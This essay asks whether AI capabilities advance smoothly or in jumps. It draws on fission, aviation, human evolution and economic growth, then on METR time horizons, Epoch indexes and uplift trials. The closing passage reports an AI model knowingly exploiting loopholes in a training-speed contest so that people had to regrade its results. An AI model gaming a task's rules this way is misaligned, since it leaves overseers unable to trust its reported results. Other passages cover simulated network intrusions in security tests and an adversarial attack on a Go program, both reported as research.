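The physicist Leo Szilard had been looking since 1933 for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each particle that breaks up an atom's nucleus releases more particles that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that scientists keep dangerous results among themselves. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. In December 1938, scientists discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. When the news reached Szilard and Enrico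 Fermi in New York in January 1939, both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

A chain reaction would need each fission to release more than one neutron on average, to allow for losses. In March 1939 Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results secret. Scientists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. The Americans and British were willing. Joliot's group refused, partly because a news agency's confused report made it look as if the facts were already leaking in America. On 22 April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to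 four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in both Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

Within four months of the discovery, anyone who read the right journal could see the danger, but the best-informed people still expected no bomb for many years. Joliot's group, Fermi and Niels Bohr all doubted that one was practical, because everyone was picturing a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would have failed. Nobody had yet seriously considered the two methods that worked, which were separating out the rare form of uranium that splits easily and making the new element plutonium.

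Secrecy came gradually in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper arguing that a reactor would probably work. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi was furious at the idea of hiding this result, but a senior colleague eventually asked him to keep quiet. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption later that year and gave up on it. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't realised their work was relevant to bombs, published the first step towards plutonium. Protests over the publication helped Gregory Breit, another physicist, to set up a committee that vetted papers for American journals. Within weeks the committee had stopped open publication in the field, with no government involvement.

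Even then outsiders could learn something. In a February 1941 letter to the Soviet defence commissar, Maslov used mostly foreign papers to argue that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. A year or so later Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to a profile of Flerov by Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin. He could not tell from the missing articles how far the work had got.

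The people inside the project measured this with k, the multiplication factor from Yudkowsky's comparison. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that each free neutron leads to, and it must exceed 1 for the reaction to grow. They built "piles" of graphite (a form of carbon) and uranium that were much too small to sustain a reaction, measured how neutron density fell with distance from a source, and calculated what k would be in an infinitely large pile of the same design. The table gives the main steps, drawing on Weart and on *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945.

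| Date | Development | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | Fission confirmed | All physicists, and newspaper readers soon after |
| April 1939 | Enough neutrons for a possible chain reaction | Readers of *Nature* |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon will work in a reactor | A few American physicists |
| Autumn 1941 | k is about 0.87 | The project and its government committee |
| May 1942 | k is about 0.98 | The project |
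| July 1942 | k is 1.007 | The project |
| 2 December 1942 | First self-sustaining reaction | The project, with a small group present |
| August 1945 | Bombs destroy two cities | Everyone |

Measurements of k therefore rose for more than a year before the reaction, and the bomb came over two and a half years after that. In the autumn of 1941, according to Smyth, everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but nobody could be sure it would pass 1. In 1942 k rose largely because companies learned to make cleaner uranium oxide and graphite. A shortage of material, not of ideas, then delayed a full-sized pile for most of the year. In July a chemical works in St. Louis began delivering 30 tons of purified oxide a month, and an outsider would have learned more from its order books than from reading every physics journal.

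The builders also crossed the threshold in an orderly way. They measured the neutron activity as they added each layer and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size, so they knew in advance which layer would make the pile critical. That layer came sooner than planned, at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. With the neutron-absorbing strips out, the real pile had a k of about 1.0006, and Smyth puts its peak output on the first day at half a watt.

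About 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some by as much as a minute, so a nuclear pile just above the threshold speeds up slowly. With a control strip one centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. If every neutron had come out at once, it would have grown almost instantly. The builders had measured this delay beforehand.

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace argues that the bomb belongs on the list of large jumps because nuclei store vastly more energy than chemical bonds do, with nothing in between. Chain reactions don't explain the jump, since ordinary explosives rely on them too. Grace says people confuse two events: a nuclear pile going from inert to reactive, and explosives becoming thousands of times more powerful per kilogram. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, another 2015 post, Grace adds that the first bombs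 couldn't have been feeble, since a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that engineers later built very small bombs, including one equal to about ten tons of TNT. The reply was that even those are extremely powerful for their weight.

Explosive power per kilogram jumped in a single day with the first nuclear weapons, while the cost of destruction fell quickly but over several years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of building one of the early bombs at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with around $10,500 for ordinary TNT. Including the wartime project's factories and research raises the figure for the early bombs to about $111,000. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that by 1950 nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper than conventional bombing per death caused.

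AI Impacts has also suggested, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, that governments thought the bomb worth a significant share of national income as soon as they took it seriously. If so, they were slow to take it seriously. Physicists first approached the US Navy in March 1939, and the Navy asked them to keep it informed. By November 1941, almost three years after the discovery of fission, the American committee had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in total, according to Smyth. A single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

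Aviation, by contrast, began with a feeble version that improved for years before it mattered. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But early planes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. When a plane finally had the range, in 1919, it was roughly four times as fast as the best liner, so all the progress in speed since 1903 showed up in the transatlantic record on one day. Airspeed itself did not jump more than ten years ahead of its trend until 1956. Someone could have predicted roughly when planes would overtake ships by tracking their range and speed, but not by tracking Atlantic crossings alone.

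### Human evolution

Chimpanzees and humans are closely related but have had very different effects on the world. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky treats this contrast as slight evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold, reached when a missing component is added.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains grew roughly three or four times larger. Evolution worked in much the same way throughout, by keeping small random changes that helped. If each further gain in ability had required exponentially more brain or time, progress should have slowed drastically. Instead, the last part of the process produced a species that went to the moon. Yudkowsky infers that returns to improving a mind did not diminish steeply, at least over this range. An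 AI project that kept improving its system at an ordinary pace might then see similarly large gains in ability.

One reply, from Christiano, is that evolution was not selecting apes for skill with technology. It selected for survival and reproduction, and it is far from clear that early humans were dramatically better at these than their relatives. AI Impacts infers that if evolution had been selecting for technology all along, it could probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. The gap between chimps and humans would then reflect a change in what evolution selected for. AI developers who aim for useful skills should therefore find the intermediate versions.

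This weakens the inference but doesn't refute it. Developers can train only for abilities they know how to measure, and they may be neglecting one that matters as much as whatever humans acquired. If so, AI could go through a period like the one in which our ancestors' brains were growing but had not yet produced advanced technology.

The other reply is that culture explains much of human success. A person who grows up alone invents very little. Language let people keep what others had discovered, so each generation started further along, and AI Impacts suggests that human success may owe more to this collective intelligence than to superior individuals. Chimpanzees also learn from one another but accumulate much less, so some change in the brain must have come first. But a modest change could have had these vast effects by letting knowledge build up over hundreds of thousands of years, so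 the effects don't show that the change was large.

It is unclear whether the growth of human culture is evidence for or against a rapid AI takeoff. Language models start with much of what humans have written, so they can't get the same boost from it again. But AI systems could pass new discoveries to one another in seconds, and might build up knowledge in far less time than the millennia it took people.

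A related argument is that if larger brains alone made people far more capable, even though they were only somewhat larger, then more hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that developers would already have noticed such an easy way to improve their systems and would be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time AI came near human level. Hardware would produce a surprise only if the chance to benefit from it appeared suddenly.

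Whether an observer could have foreseen the rise of humans depends on what they measured. Measuring skulls every hundred thousand years would have shown a clear increase in brain size over two million years. Stone tools would have shown much less change, since our ancestors made hand axes in much the same form for over a million years. People with brains of roughly modern size appeared about 300,000 years ago, and after that, measuring skulls would have provided little further warning. For most of the time since, an observer judging *Homo sapiens* by its tools would have seen a moderately successful species of ape. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96% of our species' history had passed.

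Brain size, the measurement that gave early notice, had therefore levelled off long before humans had their largest effects. A visitor who knew that brain size mattered, and that language had changed how brains were used, might have guessed what was coming, but would have needed a theory to do so and had no earlier species to base it on.

### Farming and industry

The world economy is a more direct comparison, because its history is a record of growth itself. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods of steady growth, which he calls modes. Output doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years after farming spread, and around every 15 years with industry.

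The first change multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and the second by about 60. If a third change had a similar effect, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also noted in a 2008 article that each change took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If the next one followed that pattern, it would be complete within 15 years of starting, and perhaps much sooner. The analogy sets no lower limit on how long the transition would take.

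Under this reading, people can't use steady growth to predict when the next growth mode will start. Output had been doubling at about the same pace for thousands of years before industry, and a forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have been right every century until industrial growth began.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a different account in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and for most of history better technology fed more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and population rises as far as technology allows, then

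dP/dt = aP²

where P is population and a is a constant. This is the power law with p = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer found that population had in fact grown faster when it was larger, over most of a million years. He also had a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By the time Europeans arrived, the larger the region had been, and so the more people it could support, the more advanced its technology was.

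On Kremer's account, farming and industry are parts of a single accelerating curve, and the acceleration itself was the sign of what was coming. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes a similar view of the last 10,000 years of world output, which it describes as hyperbolic. An observer with good records could have seen each doubling arrive sooner than the last and expected the trend to continue.

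Nobody had such records, and we still don't. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put world population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 170 to 400 million in AD 1. Depending on the estimates used, population doubled on average every 1,150 to 2,450 years. With the average this uncertain, it is hard to tell whether growth during the farming era was steady, as Hanson's modes require, or speeding up, as Kremer's equation requires.

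The accelerating curve has also failed once. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked within about ten years of their paper and has since fallen by more than half, because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. That broke the link in Kremer's loop between extra wealth and extra people. AI might restore the loop, since a company can spend its profits on more AI workers, which is one reason some economists take explosive growth seriously. But a trend can fit for thousands of years and still stop fitting just when it would have become dramatic, as this one did.

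The agricultural and industrial revolutions both had precursors. In the Middle East, people harvested wild cereals and lived in villages for thousands of years before they had fully domesticated crops. Before industry, Europe had printing, organized science and a growing trade in coal, and Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from mines in 1712, generations before steam transformed transport. Some of the precursors show up in data. AI Impacts found that book production in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to every 43 soon after the printing press was invented.

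It is much less likely that anyone at the time could have understood these developments. When output doubles every 900 years, it grows by about 4% in a fifty-year life, and a single bad harvest would hide that. The first farmers couldn't have noticed that growth had become hundreds of times faster, because it was still too slow to perceive.

People in the eighteenth century were better placed to notice the economic change under way, but some of the cleverest still missed it. Thomas Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply, which was true of the past, but he published this in 1798, when Britain was already becoming the first country to escape that limit. Famous inventions weren't a reliable guide either. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, is known as a turning point, but Grace reports that American cotton production was growing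 just as fast before it as afterwards, and that earlier gins may have been bigger advances.

Hanson's estimates suggest that farming replaced hunting, while industry at first worked alongside farming and depended on it, which made the transition to industry smoother. If AI workers likewise depend on people for some time to do tasks AI can't do, growth should pick up visibly before it takes off. If they replace people outright, the change could look more like the arrival of farming, but over a shorter period because the world now changes faster.

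### What these cases can support

The rate of large jumps in the AI Impacts study is a reasonable starting point for a question about one specified measure. It suggests that a benchmark named today has about a 1% chance of making a large, robust jump in the next ten years, and the true figure for an average trend is probably lower. Questions about AI are rarely so specific. If fifty measures each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one jumping would be about 40%, and people would then remember the one that did.

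A base rate also can't override a known mechanism. Ballistic missiles could carry bombs across the Atlantic many times faster than planes could, and Grace argues that this was foreseeable because a missile has to reach a certain speed to travel that far. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted the jump better from that than from the average over 38 trends. Likewise, if developers have good reason to expect smooth progress in some ability, a past jump like the Paris Gun gives them little reason to doubt it.

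The economy as a whole has gone through two transitions, or three counting the arrival of humans. They show that growth can become many times faster and stay that way, but not how long the next change would take. Hanson and Kremer disagree on whether the transitions were separate events at all.

These histories also provide little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers looked for jumps that had occurred and historians of fission write about the project that worked. A government deciding whether to act on an early sign would also need to know how often such signs led to nothing. Szilard's first warnings, in the mid-1930s, concerned reactions that could never have worked, and hardly anyone would remember them if scientists hadn't discovered uranium fission four years later.

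## Whether AI capabilities have risen smoothly or in jumps

AI has a much shorter history than ships or bridges, but researchers have measured its progress far more often. Their measurements show both smooth improvement and abilities that appeared within months, sometimes in the same models.

### Two curves from one improvement

In the earlier example, an AI must get all 100 steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent. At 95% reliability per step, its chance of finishing is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The table also shows the length of task that the AI would finish half the time.

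| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Task length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

The length in the last column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles each time the error rate halves. If errors halve every four months, the length rises in a straight line on a logarithmic chart. At that rate, success on the 100-step task goes from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half, which looks like a breakthrough in the middle column. Anyone who tests that task only every other year will see a jump.

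AI models' mistakes are not independent of one another. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, nearly all the tasks would show mixed results. So a smooth rise in the average can be made up of many small jumps, as models become able to do one task after another.

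Capability indexes that combine many tests describe both patterns with one formula. A common version comes from school testing:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply success depends on ability. For the chance of success to go from 10% to 90%, θ must rise by 4.4/a. If ability rises by 15 points a year, a question with a = 1 goes from mostly failed to mostly solved in three and a half months, while a question with a = 0.1 takes almost three years.

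### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and they listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

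Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, which made it a small version of the 100-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

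Later work partly supported both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even when answers get partial credit. The scoring method therefore doesn't explain every jump. But this general error falls smoothly as models grow, so the jump occurs at a fixed point on a predictable curve. Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict that point by giving weaker models extra training on the task in question. On the tasks they tested, they could predict an ability that would appear with up to four times as much computing power, which is perhaps a year ahead at the rate developers have been scaling up.

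The claim that emergence is unpredictable is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022. But the method requires an existing test for the ability, and partial credit doesn't help a user who needs the right answer to a sum.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In October 2015, when the best other Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. After three days of training, a successor that learned without any human games won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Yudkowsky cited this successor in 2017 as evidence for his side of the foom debate. AlphaZero, announced that December, used the same approach for chess and surpassed the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training.

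The developers saw AlphaZero go from random moves to the best chess play in the world in a single four-hour training run on thousands of specialized chips, but the record for computer chess rose only modestly. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. The record in Go rose much more sharply, which fits Christiano's point that no large lab had worked on the game before.

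Andy Jones showed in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that programs of this kind improve quite smoothly. Jones trained many of them on the board game Hex, with different amounts of computing power and different board sizes. Over most of the range, a program with twice the training of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. A forecaster who knew this in 2015 might have expected something like AlphaGo if they had also known how much computing power DeepMind was about to use, but nobody outside the company knew that.

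Researchers also found that Go programs' lead over humans was less complete than their much higher ratings implied. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong program built on AlphaZero's methods. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent itself. People then learned to beat KataGo the same way.

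### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress on a broader set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to do it, which it either measures by paying people to do the task or estimates. It then reads each model's horizon off a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

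| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These estimates depend on which tasks METR uses. When it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and repaired some old ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

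The scale may also be uneven. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. Some of the speed-up since 2024 could come from models passing through this 2-to-30-minute range, because the best models then had horizons of several minutes.

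The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, all of which lies above it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take people about a work week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The rise from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 matches that rate, at 5.3 doublings in 19 months. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

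Models are also far from dependable on tasks at their 50% horizon. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% chance of success on a six-hour task essentially useless, because a model would complete three such tasks in a row only one time in eight. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton found that models had become much more accurate on a set of research questions but hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overestimate the 80% horizon on work that staff actually gave their models, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam's comparison concerns the level of ability rather than how smoothly it rises, so progress on messy work could be just as smooth while running a year or two behind.

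### The public index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, has risen steadily, but faster since April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year after. The change coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results.

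Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested what kind of change this was by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the next six months. Three of the four measures had sped up: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so the data contain both a jump and an acceleration. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well.

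The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration. Still, the three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers.

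Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The new score is 20 points above the 154 that Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro just under a year earlier, compared with a trend of 15 points. The interval around the Gemini score runs from about 152 to 158, so the true gain may have been close to the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score notable but "just one data point".

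### From failure to success within months

Some individual tests changed far more abruptly than the index. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the tier's one remaining problem that no AI had solved. If each problem were a long series of independent steps, the error rate per step would have had to fall about 120-fold, halving every two months. That is nearly twice as fast as METR's time horizon was doubling.

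The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had never done so. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-run company's network.

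In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the institute's easier networks, which was small and weakly defended. That result gave some months of notice that a model might also beat the harder network, which people following only the harder test did not have.

Graded scores can provide similar notice for work that a computer can't check. One task in METR's November update required models to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, so a yes-or-no test would have shown no change. But staff had rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If the next model's designs are usable, its success will look sudden only to people who haven't seen the grades. This task is more relevant to a takeoff than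 most benchmarks are, because choosing what to test is part of AI research.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and held it back from general release. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. He considers four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or the product of an unusually large training run. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case fast progress would continue. Or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal.

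Other measurements couldn't settle the matter. METR's test had few tasks that were hard enough. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR declined to give precise figures above that level. Epoch had published no score for the model. Outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and found the model roughly on trend, but a reader of Todd's essay pointed out that this analysis used the same data and only added OpenAI's and Google's models to the comparison. A leap for Anthropic could then partly reflect catching up with its competitors.

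Mythos Preview may have come from a larger training run. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company can increase model size that much only occasionally, so the increase brings later progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend in Anthropic's own chart. However, large runs don't reliably produce leaps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that larger runs and more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

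In the spring, a general acceleration caused by AI help with research seemed the least likely explanation. Todd estimated that such help raised the pace of progress to about 1.2 times normal, far too little to explain a pace of three times normal, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers.

It takes time to tell a jump from an acceleration. Imagine an index that has been rising by 15 points a year. In one case, a new model adds 6 points at once and the old rate then resumes. In another, the rate doubles to 30. After five months, the index has risen by about 12 points in both cases. After a year, it has risen by 21 in the first and 30 in the second. If single scores can be off by about three points, an observer needs most of a year to tell which case is real.

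By November, results from later models pointed to both a jump and a faster pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone were still consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview and no change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's assessment ruled that out. A forum user who replotted METR's chart, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if progress also becomes 1.63 times as fast afterwards. This is one person's fit to a handful of points, but it agrees with the other evidence, since a larger training run can explain the jump in spring but not why later models kept gaining at a faster rate.

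### What was predictable

Extrapolation could have predicted the overall level of ability fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Extending that by 361 days, to the date of METR's November 2026 update, gives 19, 36 or 89 hours, depending on which of the three doubling times METR had published in January is used. The actual horizon was about 40 hours. The hard part was choosing among the doubling times. Cotra, who works at METR, had a middle forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be no more than about 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

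Particular abilities were harder to foresee because estimating a question's difficulty, b in the testing formula, requires some models that solve it and some that fail. If every model fails, the results show only that b is above present ability. Testing an easier version of the same task narrows the range, as the small network did for the large one. Until a model has at least partial success, even a perfect forecast of the index cannot be used to predict when a particular ability will appear.

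Changes in the pace of progress were the least predictable of all. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, argued that the faster trend came from a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026. The earlier acceleration, which began in 2024, took a long time to confirm. In March 2025, METR mentioned that progress might have sped up, based on six data points. Epoch's finding that the index had accelerated in April 2024 relied on models released as late as November 2025, some 19 months after the change. In the power-law example, a developer had nine months between a doubled pace and one too fast to respond to, so a public that needed 19 months to confirm the doubling would learn of it ten months too late.

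## What experiments show about AI doing AI research

Capability scores measure what AI can do alone on a fixed set of tasks. They don't directly measure whether research is speeding up, which is the sign a government or developer would most want to catch early. Some experimenters have tested this by timing people working with and without AI. Others have had AI work alone on a research problem and compared its results with people's.

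### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected a 24% reduction, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

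The slowdown no longer applies because the tools have improved a great deal, but the misjudgment still matters. Asking people how much AI helps them is the easiest way to look for an acceleration, and AI companies do ask their staff. These developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But they were working on large projects they already knew thoroughly, where AI could help least, so people in other jobs may judge better.

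People can also time themselves correctly and still give a misleading answer about how much AI helps. METR (2026) therefore tried to separate speed from value in a survey of AI users, where value meant what a person's team or managers would find valuable. Suppose an AI takes an hour to make charts that would have taken a researcher ten hours. The work is ten times faster, but if the researcher would not otherwise have made the charts, and they are worth an hour of ordinary work, the lab has gained nothing.

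### Why the trial stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 people, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
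| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse. Other developers worked on something else while they waited for an agent to finish, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

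An invented example shows how much the missing tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and five hours on the other four, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first six, METR measures a saving of 10%.

The data give some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the results and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. AI would presumably have sped up the tasks they kept out of the trial even more. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but it calls this kind of trial unreliable.

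This problem will probably get worse, because randomized trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer people will be willing as AI becomes more useful. Their refusal is some evidence that AI is useful, but after the first trial, we can't treat developers' preferences as a measure of how useful it is.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on speeding up the same model-training script. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

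That is a large difference for four months, but it comes from one task with a clear score. If such tasks filled half of a researcher's time and the other work took as long as before, research as a whole would go about 1.3 times as fast. The pilot also compares only two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with using no AI.

### Improving a known score

AI working alone has done best where a computer can score every attempt. One contest is to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds with a new way of training on less detailed images. It also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to find out how much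 of the improvement was real.

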